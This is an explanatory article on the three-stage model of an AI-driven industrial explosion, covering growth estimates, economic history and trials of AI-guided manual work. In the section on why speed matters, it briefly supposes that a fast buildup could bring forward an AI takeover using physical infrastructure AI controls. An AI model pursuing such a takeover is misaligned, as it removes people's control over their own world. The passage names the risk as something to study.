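# The three-stage model of an AI-driven industrial explosion: directed human labour, robot factories, nanotechnology

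## What is the three-stage model of an industrial explosion?

An industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical production, driven by machines that build more machines. The three-stage model describes how that growth could start and how fast it could become. It begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a sequence in which AI first directs human workers, then robot factories build more robot factories, and finally very small machines take over manufacturing.

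Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar work at Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of AI. They published the model in May 2025 as a "rough research note" to get feedback and start a discussion. They warned that they were "less confident in its methods and conclusions". Their numbers are order-of-magnitude estimates from wage data, factory accounts and comparisons with living organisms, and they put no dates on the stages.

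The term "industrial explosion" follows the older idea of an intelligence explosion, which is very fast growth in AI ability driven by AI that improves AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill write in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that progress in AI might accelerate once AI systems can design and build more capable ones. In an industrial explosion, the feedback loop runs through physical capital, which is the stock of factories, machines, buildings and infrastructure.

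Factories already make the parts of other factories, but the supply of people keeps industry from growing explosively today. Suppose ten workers with ten machines make 100 units a day. Twenty workers with twenty machines will make about 200, a pattern economists call constant returns to scale. Ten workers with twenty machines will make far fewer than 200, because nobody is free to run the extra machines. The explanation of explosive growth in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* relies on constant returns to scale. A firm can reinvest its earnings in machines, but an economy cannot reinvest its output in a larger workforce unless robots can do the workers' jobs.

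### The three stages

In the first stage, AI-directed human labour, people do the physical work while AI plans it and instructs them. A worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone so that an AI system can follow the job and give advice in real time. With data from many workers, AI could also redesign the processes of whole factories, or coordinate a large project by tracking everyone on it and adjusting the plan. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to come first because it requires progress only in AI's cognitive abilities. They think it could spread quickly in principle, though regulation and people's willingness to adapt would set the actual pace. Many office workers would move into manual jobs because their cognitive labour would no longer be useful. They estimate that physical output would grow about tenfold in total before the limits of the human body constrained production.

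Autonomous robot factories, the second stage, are factories, mines and machines that together can reproduce themselves without human labour. Davidson and Hadshar picture a large array of equipment in which some machines make parts for others and which as a whole can make everything it consists of, rather than a single robot that assembles a copy of itself. Many of the early robots may be humanoid, because most of today's equipment suits human operators, but designs would move away from the human shape once factories no longer had to accommodate people. People would hand over work gradually, keeping the tasks at which they have a strong comparative advantage until robots do those better too. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour, the stock of robots could double in about a year.

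The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that build a wide range of structures. The argument is that small things are quicker to build. Bacteria multiply faster than large organisms, and a small object has more surface area relative to its mass, so it can take in material at a higher rate. When full-sized factories cannot work any faster, engineers can still gain speed by shrinking the machines. Davidson and Hadshar base their top speed, a doubling in days or weeks, on animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Both animals have brains, and a machine that must follow complex instructions would also need one in some form. Davidson and Hadshar treat this speed as an upper bound, but they don't limit it strictly to nanotechnology. A rough calculation in their appendix has ordinary robots reaching similar speeds through accumulated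 improvements in manufacturing, so the second and third stages are less distinct than their names suggest.

### A one-time gain and a growth rate

The tenfold figure describes a one-time gain in output, while the two doubling times describe continuing growth. For an economy that makes 100 units of goods a year, a tenfold gain raises output to 1,000 units, where it stays. If output instead doubles every year, it passes 1,000 units after about three years and four months and reaches about 102,000 after ten years.

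A quantity that grows continuously at a rate g per year is e^(gt) times its starting size after t years. It has doubled when e^(gt) equals 2, so its doubling time is ln(2)/g, or about 0.69/g years. A growth rate of 0.69 a year therefore means one doubling a year. The world economy now doubles roughly every fifteen years, which is a growth rate of about 0.046 a year. Doubling every week would mean a rate of about 36 a year.

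A one-time gain can look just like sustained growth while it is under way. In the version of *The industrial explosion* posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2025, Davidson and Hadshar wrote that AI-directed human labour could bring its tenfold increase "within a few years". If that took three years, output would grow about 2.15-fold each year, slightly faster than the yearly doubling they expect from the first robot factories. An observer in the second year could not tell from production statistics whether growth was about to stop. The observer would need to know whether machines had begun to replace the human workers.

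Davidson and Hadshar measure growth in the first stage by total physical output, and in the second by the number of robots and other physical actuators (machines that move or shape things). At the start of the second stage, robots would be few compared with human workers, so their number could double several times before they added much to total production.

| Stage | Who does the physical work | Claimed speed | What ends the stage |
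|---|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People, instructed by AI | About tenfold in total, once | People can only work so efficiently |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines, directed by AI | Doubling in about a year at first, then faster | Machines of ordinary size cannot be built any faster |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines | Doubling in days or weeks | Energy and matter on Earth run short |

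In the most thorough test of the yearly doubling so far, the physicist Damon Binder used official records of what industries buy from one another and also arrived at a doubling time of roughly a year. He explained this in Forethought's 2026 interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*.

### Why physical growth would follow cognitive growth

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion because they expect AI to master cognitive tasks first. Cognitive tasks, especially in AI research, are less varied than physical ones. People record cognitive work in documents and meeting notes, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Cognitive work is also entirely virtual, so AI can do it without the practical difficulties of acting in the physical world.

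They give two reasons why the industrial explosion would also run more slowly once it had begun. One is that AI is improving faster than robotics. By their figures, the computation AI chips deliver per dollar doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of algorithms doubles every year or less. Because these gains multiply, the amount of AI work a dollar buys doubles about every eight months. They think robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. The range is wide because it is based on two different Goldman Sachs figures: a recent fall in robot costs of 40 per cent a year, and an earlier forecast of 15 to 20 per cent. The gap is not large if costs fall by 40 per cent a year, since robots would then improve about half as quickly as AI.

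The other, more important reason is delay, because each turn of the industrial loop requires something to be physically built. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as it has trained it, but it needs years to make millions of humanoid robots after perfecting the design. Building a complex factory from nothing also takes longer than the months needed to train an AI system.

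According to the 80,000 Hours article, the software loop would probably fade as algorithmic research meets diminishing returns, while industrial growth, though slower, could keep accelerating until it reached physical limits. Those limits are distant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that human energy production equals roughly 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

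### Why the speed matters

Davidson and Hadshar give several reasons to care how fast the industrial explosion would be. Some technologies may not advance quickly until the explosion begins, because research on them needs physical infrastructure for experiments. A fast explosion would feed back into AI by expanding the supply of energy and computing power. It could also bring forward an AI takeover, since many of the ways AI might overthrow humanity depend on new physical infrastructure that AI controls.

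The remaining reason is that a nation that led in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. The size of that advantage depends almost entirely on the doubling time of its industry. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman works through a case in which a state's robotic industry doubles twelve times in a year. A rival one year behind would then face an industry 4,096 times as large as it was at the start of that year. With one doubling a year, the leader's industry would be only twice as large.

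Competition of this kind is one of the incentives that Davidson and Hadshar expect to drive the process. Another is the prospect of cheap physical labour, which could relieve hunger and disease and give everyone the comfort that only the very rich have now. They expect an industrial explosion to pass through all three stages if people don't intervene, but they don't consider any stage inevitable, because people may choose to stop industrial expansion at some point.

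### Where the idea came from

The economist Robin Hanson had already made the central argument in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson divides human history into three modes of growth. The foraging economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy doubled about every 1,000 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. He reasons that if the next jump resembles the earlier ones, the economy will double every month or faster. He proposes that this could happen if machines replaced nearly all workers, because factories can double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, and growth is limited by how slowly the number of workers increases.

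Economists call the result an AK model, because output equals the stock of capital, K, multiplied by a constant, A. If the economy reinvests everything and nothing wears out, capital grows at the rate A. Monthly doubling requires a growth rate of about 8.3 a year, so every dollar of capital would have to produce more than eight dollars of new capital annually. That is about twelve times the rate needed for Davidson and Hadshar's yearly doubling.

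Hanson also disagrees with Davidson and Hadshar about the order of events. He doubts that an intelligence explosion would cause the next jump, and argues that if such an explosion requires machines at least as smart as humans, it will come only after factories can make substitutes for workers. His argument holds if machines learn to do physical and cognitive work at about the same time. Davidson and Hadshar assume a gap between the two, and the state of robotics when they wrote supports them. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, when AI models were already outscoring experts with doctorates on science questions.

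Shulman came closest to describing the full sequence. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, he described a world in which human workers are "more valuable for their hands than their heads". An untrained person wears a smartphone on a headset, and an AI that sees and hears the job coaches each movement. Shulman thought that raising the typical worker's productivity worldwide towards rich-country levels could by itself bring a five- or tenfold gain, leaving aside the time needed to build new tools for those workers. Moving people out of offices could also expand a rich country's supply of manual labour about tenfold. He pointed out that even factory workers spend much of their time looking and deciding, so AI would free many of their hours for manual work.

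He wanted those hands to build robots. The car industry makes over 60 million vehicles a year, and he estimated that the same mass of machinery would be enough for a billion human-sized robots. In less than a year the robots would together produce more than human manual labour does, and the robot industry could then double in months. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he applied the idea to chip factories, whose expansion is limited more by scarce skills than by a shortage of people. With AI supplying the skills, people could do the physical work until there were enough robots. Shulman thus treats directed labour mainly as a short step towards robots, while Davidson and Hadshar treat it as a stage with a measurable gain of its own. Davidson knew this line of thought well. Shulman had advised him on an earlier report about the speed of AI progress, and that report grew out of Shulman's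 own work.

Davidson and Hadshar draw on Eric Drexler's work for the third stage. They cite *Nanosystems* (1992) on why small machines can build faster and *Radical Abundance* (2013) on how nanotechnology might arise. Shulman, however, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Drexler's proposals remained controversial and that he preferred not to rely on them, since he could reach many of the same conclusions without them.

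MacAskill and Moorhouse published most of the model's elements in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, two months before Davidson and Hadshar's note appeared. The paper describes AI managing the people who build the first robots, output doubling every few years or even months, and peak doubling times of days or weeks. It discusses nanotechnology separately, under destructive technologies. Davidson and Hadshar added the sequence of stages, a speed for each, and a reason why each would give way to the next.

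Davidson returned to the model with MacAskill in Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world* (22 January 2026), where the stages are AI-directed human labour, autonomous replicators and atomically precise manufacturing. "Replicators" is broader than "robot factories", since it covers any system of machines that can copy itself. The new name for the last stage is narrower. The original note mostly refers to machines "on a very small scale", which might include engineered microbes. Atomically precise manufacturing means guiding reactive molecules into place so that every atom of the product is where the designer wants it. That is much more demanding, and the case for doubling in days or weeks does not obviously need it, because fruit flies and rats can double that fast without it.

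## How much more could people produce if AI directed their work?

In the first stage, AI makes people better at physical work before robots replace them. The increase in output depends on how much a lack of knowledge and organisation limits production now, compared with a lack of strength, workers or machinery.

Davidson and Hadshar describe three ways AI could help. One is real-time advice to individual workers, given through a camera and microphone that each worker wears. The AI can provide knowledge, give the steps in the right order and warn of mistakes before they happen, so a novice can carry out a repair without having learned how. It cannot provide strength, and one reader of the proposal pointed out that skilled manual work also requires muscle memory, which takes practice to build.

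Process improvement uses recordings from many workers at once. If the recordings show that everyone on a packing line walks twenty metres to fetch each box, moving the boxes closer speeds up the whole line without making anyone more skilled at packing. Coordination matters most where people depend on one another's work. On a building site, a late delivery of concrete can leave electricians idle days later, and an AI system that tracks every crew could send the electricians to another floor that morning.

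Davidson and Hadshar claim only that such gains will be possible. They warn that higher productivity might come with a loss of freedom and other things people value. Pay could also become more equal, because workers who all follow AI instructions are easier to substitute for one another.

### How the estimate reaches tenfold

Davidson and Hadshar based the tenfold figure on how much workers and firms already differ, not on trials of AI guidance. They assumed that AI could bring ordinary workers and firms close to the best. They measured the differences in standard deviations, which describe how widely values spread around their average. On a normal distribution, or bell curve, about two thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the average, and only about one in 740 lies more than three above it.

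| Factor | Evidence | Calculation | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | Two studies of output in mostly manual jobs | Three standard deviations above average: 1.6 and 1.9 times | About 2 |
| Better-run organisations | Three papers on the productivity of firms | Two standard deviations above average: 1.7 to 3.7 times | About 3 |
| More manual workers | No source | Judgement | About 2 |
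| Total | | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 | About 10 |

If the number of manual workers doubles, total output grows about 5-fold at the low ends of the other two ranges and about 14-fold at the high ends. Davidson and Hadshar also think AI might help people exceed today's best human performance. They treat this as a reason to round up, but don't estimate the size of the effect.

### Ordinary and excellent workers

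Their first evidence on workers is that US labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour. The top of that range is twice the bottom but only a third above the middle, and pay also varies with local conditions, so wages are weak evidence that AI direction could double an average worker's output.

Direct counts of output are more useful. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) compares people doing the same job. It corrects for measurement error, which makes people look more different than they are, and for hiring, which makes them look more alike because employers have turned away weak applicants. Excluding sales jobs, the standard deviation was 19 per cent of average output in the simplest jobs, 32 per cent in jobs of medium complexity and 48 per cent in the most complex ones. A later review, *The Validity and Utility of Selection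 Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), describes these levels as unskilled and semi-skilled work, skilled work, and managerial and professional work. A worker three standard deviations above average therefore produces about 1.6 times the average output in unskilled jobs and almost twice the average in skilled ones.

This is a demanding target, since AI would have to bring everyone to a level that one worker in 740 reaches now. Davidson and Hadshar place that worker at the 99.97th percentile, but on a normal distribution the correct figure is about the 99.87th. If they had used two standard deviations, as they did for firms, the gain would have been about 1.4 times in unskilled jobs and 1.6 times in skilled ones.

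The 1.9 in the table matches a study of a British online retailer's warehouse, *It does not matter how hard you work* (Sheveleva, Jones and Harris, 2023), which followed 540 people as they unpacked deliveries into storage. An electronic system timed 2.6 million transactions over 230 days, which let the researchers separate a person's speed from the difficulty of the product. Lasting differences between workers had a standard deviation of 0.22 in logarithms, so a difference of three standard deviations multiplies output by e^0.66, or about 1.9. The paper also reports a ratio of 1.9 between workers at the 90th percentile and workers at the 10th, which is a different comparison. A worker at the 90th percentile was only about 1.4 times as productive as the average.

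Unpacking speed depended much more on the product than on the worker. An average worker was 4.6 times as fast with easy products as with difficult ones. AI could not turn this into a 4.6-fold gain, because somebody still has to unpack the difficult products. It might raise output somewhat by matching workers to products, since Sheveleva and colleagues found signs that some workers suited some products better than others.

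The researcher David Manheim objected that the result for workers depends entirely on assuming a normal distribution. If output is fat-tailed, meaning a few people produce many times the average, the best workers are far more than twice as good and the first stage could be much larger. He added that most studies measure kinds of work in which fat tails cannot appear. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that studies usually find normally distributed output even when they measure it objectively, with clear exceptions only in relatively elite knowledge work. He accepted that the studies might miss some real differences, such as a worker's effect on team morale.

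*How much does performance differ between people?*, by Max Daniel and Todd, describes a large meta-analysis that found normal distributions of performance in jobs such as cook and mail carrier, but not in complex jobs such as attorney and physician. Todd's summary for 80,000 Hours, *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), lists conditions that produce fat tails, including output with no ceiling, complex and autonomous work, and success that leads to more success. A bricklayer's output is limited by how many bricks they can lay, but a book can sell any number of copies with no further effort from its author.

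One estimate in the review looks wrong. Daniel and Todd credit the top 1 per cent of workers in the simpler jobs with 3 to 3.7 per cent of all output, but a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 19 to 32 per cent would give them only 1.5 to 1.9 per cent.

For manual work, the size of the spread matters more than the exact shape of the curve. As a comment on *How much does performance differ between people* points out, log-normal distributions are technically fat-tailed but look almost normal when the spread is small. With the warehouse's spread of 0.22, a worker three standard deviations above average would produce about 1.7 times the average on a normal curve and 1.9 times on a log-normal one. The warehouse's raw data can also mislead, because the long tail of fast transactions came mostly from easy products and very little from exceptional people.

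Todd's answer is better supported for manual jobs. In an appendix, Davidson and Hadshar cite one study with a far wider spread, where three standard deviations correspond to 25 times the median. But the study measures performance in dollars, and they do not use it for the tenfold estimate.

All these studies compare people in similar jobs, usually within one firm or country. Another reader argued that the gain could exceed tenfold worldwide, because a company in India could hire low-skilled workers cheaply and use AI to make them highly productive. One author agreed that the estimate suits the United States better and may be too low elsewhere. He or she also acknowledged that things other than workers' ability may limit output in poorer countries, and that instruction alone may not bring people up to the level of the best.

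### Ordinary and excellent firms

Better organisation contributes the most. Davidson and Hadshar count two standard deviations for firms instead of three because part of a firm's advantage comes from its equipment, which AI could improve only slowly without advanced robots.

The result depends heavily on which measure of productivity is used. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour, while total factor productivity compares output with all measured inputs, including machinery. According to IZA World of Labor's *The importance of measuring dispersion in firm-level outcomes*, firms in the same industry often differ by about 3 to 1 in labour productivity but by only 2 to 1 in total factor productivity. If these ratios compare the 90th percentile with the 10th, as is usual in such research, a firm two standard deviations above average has about 2.4 times the average labour productivity,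 or 1.7 times the average total factor productivity. The lower figure is relevant when machinery stays the same, because a firm with high output per worker may just own better machines.

Better planning could not remove all of the remaining gap, because some firms lag after trying something new that did not work. *Productivity Dispersion, Entry, and Growth in U.S. Manufacturing Industries* (Cunningham, Foster and colleagues, 2021), one of the three papers behind the estimate, tested the idea that innovation brings new businesses into an industry. Their experiments first widen the gaps between firms, then raise productivity as the failures close. The data supported this idea, especially in high-tech industries.

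Heavy tails are also a bigger problem for firms than for manual workers. Yang, Heinrich and colleagues found in *Measuring productivity dispersion* that value added per worker is so heavy-tailed across firms that a Lévy stable distribution fits it better than the main alternatives. A heavy-tailed distribution of this kind has no finite standard deviation. The figure calculated from a sample depends on which extreme firms are in it, so "two standard deviations above average" does not identify a fixed level of performance.

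Binder estimated a much smaller gain in May 2026, in his work on how fast an automated economy could grow. He used US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures on the spread of plant productivity, which cover all 86 manufacturing industries it classifies. A plant at the 90th percentile produces roughly 50 per cent more than an average plant from the same inputs. To estimate how much of this difference AI could remove, Binder drew on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which had linked about a third of the spread to management practices, research, information technology and workers' education. He thought AI could plausibly substitute for each of these, and attributed the rest of the spread to pricing, location and measurement error.

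Closing a third of the gap would raise an average plant's output by about 12 to 15 per cent. Binder assumed 10 per cent outside manufacturing. His estimate covers only what good plants already do, so it leaves out any new methods AI might discover. But it includes the effect of workers' education, so it partly overlaps with the gain from better workers, which Davidson and Hadshar count separately.

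Bloom and other colleagues tested the effect of better management directly in *Does Management Matter? Evidence from India* (2013). They gave large textile companies near Mumbai free advice from an international consulting firm. Every plant received a month of diagnosis, and a randomly chosen group then received four months of help adopting practices such as recording defects, tracking stock and maintaining machines on schedule. In the first year, productivity in that group rose 17 per cent relative to the other plants, through better quality, greater efficiency and smaller inventories.

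The companies had not adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information, which AI could supply cheaply. AI might also make the improvement last. When the researchers returned about nine years later, the treated plants had dropped around half of the practices they had adopted, often because managers had left or directors lacked time. But Davidson and Hadshar expect a threefold gain, a rise of 200 per cent, which is about twelve times what the consultants achieved. India should have been a favourable place to look for large gains, since IZA World of Labor reports wider productivity differences there than in the United States.

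### Moving office workers into manual jobs

The last factor is a doubling of manual labour as AI takes over cognitive work. This requires at least half of all labour to be non-manual today, and if the share is exactly half, all non-manual workers must switch to manual work. If a third of workers have cognitive jobs and half of them switch, the manual workforce grows by only a quarter.

A reader who raised this problem noted that manual workers already far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide, and expected many office workers to prefer unemployment benefits or a basic income to physical work. Subsistence farmers are a larger reserve of labour than office workers. High wages could draw them into factories while tractors replaced them in the fields, but the tractors would have to be built first.

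A rich country has more office workers to move into physical work, so Shulman could suggest a tenfold expansion there. But the multiplication in the tenfold estimate assumes that newcomers perform as well as existing workers. A former accountant would have to perform as well as the best of 740 labourers, with AI advice in place of experience.

### When the machines stay the same

Even if each factor is right, multiplying them together could give the wrong answer. Twice as many workers with the same machines will produce less than twice as much, because they have to share the machines. Better workers also can't produce more once every machine is running at full speed.

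Economists often model output as Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3). K is the stock of machines and buildings, and L is effective labour, meaning the number of workers multiplied by how much each gets done. A is total factor productivity, which better management can raise. The exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to capital and labour. If the number of workers doubles and each gets twice as much done, L rises fourfold. With A and K fixed, output then rises by a factor of 4^(2/3), or about 2.5.

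This formula may overstate how easily people can replace machines. Economists measure this ease of replacement by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the formula but often nearer 0.5 in estimates for manufacturing. At 0.5, quadrupling labour only doubles output, and no amount of extra labour could more than triple it, because the available machines would limit output.

| Assumptions, with machinery fixed | Output if elasticity is 1 | Output if elasticity is 0.5 |
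|---|---|---|
| Labour ×4, management ×3 (Davidson and Hadshar's values) | 7.6 times | 6 times |
| Labour ×4, management ×1.12 (low end of Binder's range) | 2.8 times | 2.2 times |
| Labour ×2, management ×1.12 | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |

The last row combines workers who are 1.6 times as productive with a manual workforce that grows by a quarter. No row reaches tenfold output, and the result depends most on how much AI improves management. If AI can triple what a firm gets from the same machinery, the gain from the first stage is still very large. The plant data and the Indian trial suggest a much smaller improvement, which would mean an immediate gain of about two or three times.

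Materials and energy further limit how much production could grow. Making ten times as many cars takes roughly ten times as much steel unless engineers redesign them, and metal and chemical plants typically run day and night already, so better-directed workers could add little there. The reader who made this point thought a tenfold increase in the same goods was infeasible, but a tenfold increase in value seemed possible to them if factories switched from cars to robots, which are worth far more per kilogram. The note, however, measures the first stage by physical output.

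Davidson and Hadshar apply a similar discount when they estimate how much AI could speed up the building of new industrial capacity. Their estimated gains for workers and firms multiply to sixfold, but they reject that figure as aggressive here and use a factor of two to four, because new factories are hard to build quickly.

### Why it happens once, and how soon

The gain stops because each source of it runs out. More instruction helps little once a worker already follows the best instructions, and an office worker can move to a factory only once. AI advice also does not create more people, so the workforce cannot expand itself the way it can when robots build more robots.

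One author explained in reply to a reader that "one-time" did not mean all at once. The increase could spread over years, but the number of people available to direct would limit its size. The author also acknowledged that AI might take years to discover new ways of organising companies, and that these could raise output more than a hundredfold, which would make "one-time gain" a misleading name.

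The May 2025 note gives no schedule, although it forecasts earlier returns from AI-directed labour than from mass-produced humanoid robots. In the forum version, Davidson and Hadshar predicted tenfold output "within a few years" but gave no supporting calculation.

Whether that promise is realistic depends on how much new machinery it requires. If the threefold gain from management is right, the first formula gives tenfold output once the stock of machines has grown about 2.3 times. Growing that much in three years means a rate of 0.28 a year, or doubling about every two and a half years. If each machine produces no more than it does now, tenfold output requires ten times as many machines. To reach that in three years, the stock would have to more than double every year, before robot factories exist to build the machines.

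## What have trials of AI-directed manual work shown so far?

Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI direction would double what each manual worker gets done. They derived that figure from differences between workers, but several experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested AI instruction itself. Guidance often helped beginners complete tasks they would otherwise have failed. Its effect on speed was less consistent. People assembled things faster but took longer over cooking and medical scans. Most of the trials were small, and few involved people who do manual work for a living.

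### What a beginner can do

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of AI help with practical laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had to learn a series of biology procedures without a teacher and choose their own materials from a stock list. They were randomly split into two groups. Both could search the internet, and one could also use the leading chatbots of the time. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

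Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the other group finished the main sequence of three tasks. At growing cells, 69 per cent of AI users succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. AI users also reached that goal about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no gain and a doubling.

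The trial's main weakness is that so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing the main sequence.

Davidson and Hadshar have in mind an AI that watches the work as it happens, whereas a chatbot responds only when asked. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (Bellos, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system closer to this, a headset that follows the wearer's progress through a camera, gives the next step and intervenes when a step comes out of order. Twelve university students made tea, sandwiches and a quesadilla, and applied a tourniquet. They did each task once unaided, once with written instructions and once with the headset, in varying order.

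With the headset, 70 per cent of first attempts succeeded, compared with 29 per cent with written instructions and 20 per cent unaided. The students made mistakes in 16 per cent of steps with the headset and 18 per cent with written instructions, so the headset may mainly have prevented the mistakes that ruin a task. It also slowed them down, to an average of 187 seconds per attempt, compared with 144 with written instructions and 106 unaided.

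Dividing the success rates by these times gives about 13 successes per hour of work with the headset and 7 with either alternative. The headset therefore nearly doubled the rate, but only on the first attempt. Students who had already used the headset once and then worked unaided succeeded 67 per cent of the time in 105 seconds, or about 23 times an hour. Someone who repeats the same job all day would soon do better without the guidance, so it is more useful for training and unfamiliar repairs than for routine production. The percentages are also uncertain, because twelve people doing four tasks make only 48 first attempts, or about 16 for each kind of guidance.

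AI guidance helped beginners most in a trial of heart ultrasound. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) gave eight nurses who had never used ultrasound half a day of training and up to nine patients to practise on. The software showed them how to move the probe and recorded automatically once the picture was good enough. Each nurse then scanned 30 patients, and an expert scanned the same patients without AI. Cardiologists who did not know who had done each scan found all 240 of the nurses' scans good enough for the four main judgements. For a large vein near the heart, 78 per cent of the nurses' scans were usable, compared with 98 per cent of the experts'.

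The trial had no group of nurses working without the software, so it cannot separate the software's effect from that of the training. Some of the researchers came from the company that makes the software. *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* reports weaker results from rural and remote communities, where nurses, health workers and general physicians scanned 181 people. Of their images, 72 per cent were usable for one view and 55 per cent for the other. Physicians did better than the others, and quality improved after an operator's first ten scans.

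### Speed in assembly and repair

The most favourable evidence comes from factory work. *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* (Chinichian and Palm, 2026) reviews research on augmented reality, which lays instructions over a worker's view of the job. Across many controlled studies, it reduced time and errors in assembly and maintenance compared with paper or on-screen instructions. But Chinichian and Palm, who work for a company in the field, found that most of these studies were small and done in laboratories, and that few measured a whole production line's output or checked whether the gains lasted.

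The largest speed gain comes from *Snap, Segment, Deploy* (2025), in which nine people tried a wearable assistant on assembly tasks and their average time fell from 542 to 219 seconds. Practice could explain part of the drop, since people get faster when they repeat an assembly. In *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026), people also put surgical instruments together faster with augmented reality than with a paper manual, although the type of guidance accounted for only about 11 per cent of the variation in their times.

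Evidence from field service is thin. The maintenance company Vixxo advertises a voice assistant for technicians who repair equipment such as refrigerators and fryers. Vixxo claims in *AI in the Field* (2026) that jobs finish 10 to 15 per cent faster, but this is marketing for its own product. None of the experiments described here took place on a building site.

### Beginners and experts

The model assumes that AI can bring average workers close to the level of the best, so it depends on AI helping weaker workers more than strong ones. Research on office work supports this. In customer support, AI raised productivity by 14 per cent on average and by 34 per cent among novices, according to *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026). *Weather-Aware AI Systems versus Route-Optimization AI* (2025) cites a similar result for taxi drivers from Kanazawa and colleagues, who found that AI route advice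 raised productivity by 14 per cent, with most of the benefit going to less skilled drivers. In both jobs, the AI supplied knowledge that good workers already had, and workers needed no new physical skill to use it.

Ultrasound does require such skill, and there the pattern reversed. In *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users*, Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026) had 14 beginners and 10 trainee doctors with more experience scan the same three people with and without AI guidance. The experienced group found the correct angle in 60 per cent of scans with AI and 37 per cent without. The beginners' images did not improve with AI, and their median time rose from 75 to 136 seconds. Lenning and colleagues suspect that the beginners could not move the probe well enough to follow the advice, and think that the software's running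 quality grade encouraged people to keep trying for a better picture.

The same team repeated the experiment with an abdominal scan in *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant Window Acquisition* (2026). AI slowed both groups and did not improve their images. The beginners in both experiments had twenty minutes of instruction, far less than the nurses in Trost and colleagues' trial. Two earlier randomised trials that Lenning and colleagues summarise had somewhat better results. Among 30 nurses and other medical staff, the median image score was 5 out of 5 with AI and 4 without it, but scans took longer with AI. Among 60 army medics, AI improved two of three abdominal views without changing the time taken.

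Experience still helps when instructions are clear. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), people tried to carry out requests for help that language models had written. Experts succeeded in 74 per cent of trials and novices in 58 per cent. In hardware repair, novices succeeded about 46 per cent of the time with requests written by humans, against 63 per cent with the models' requests. That comparison is less reliable because the two sets of results came from separate studies.

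### How close the results come to a doubling

The trials measured different things, but some of their results can be expressed as multiples of what people achieved without AI.

| Work | Participants | Measure | Multiple with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly (*Snap, Segment, Deploy*) | 9 | Speed | 2.5 |
| Cooking and first aid, first attempt (Bellos and colleagues) | 12 | Successes per hour, compared with written instructions | 1.9 |
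| Laboratory biology (Hong and colleagues) | 153 | Chance of success on a typical task | 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62) |
| Heart ultrasound, experienced trainees (Lenning and colleagues) | 10 | Speed | 0.7, with better images (slowdown not statistically significant) |
| Heart ultrasound, beginners (Lenning and colleagues) | 14 | Speed | 0.55, with no better images |

Only the two smallest studies of complete tasks found close to a doubling or more. The taxi result and Vixxo's claim, which are for people already doing the job, are both below a factor of 1.2.

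Research on training suggests a similarly modest gain. Chinichian and Palm report that augmented reality improves trainees' performance by about 0.6 standard deviations on average, whereas Davidson and Hadshar assume an improvement of three standard deviations. In the British warehouse that Sheveleva and colleagues studied, a gain of 0.6 standard deviations would raise output by about 14 per cent. The conversion is rough, because trainees' test scores may vary more or less than workers' output.

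These results do not rule out a doubling with better AI. Davidson and Hadshar's first stage begins with AI that can do human cognitive work, while part of Bellos and colleagues' system used GPT-3.5, already an old model when they published. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the chatbots often recommended the wrong materials, an error that more capable models could avoid. Better models would help less when people know what to do but cannot yet do it. Both groups in that trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach hand skills better than text. A system that shows each movement might therefore help more, but people would still need practice.

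### AI as the manager

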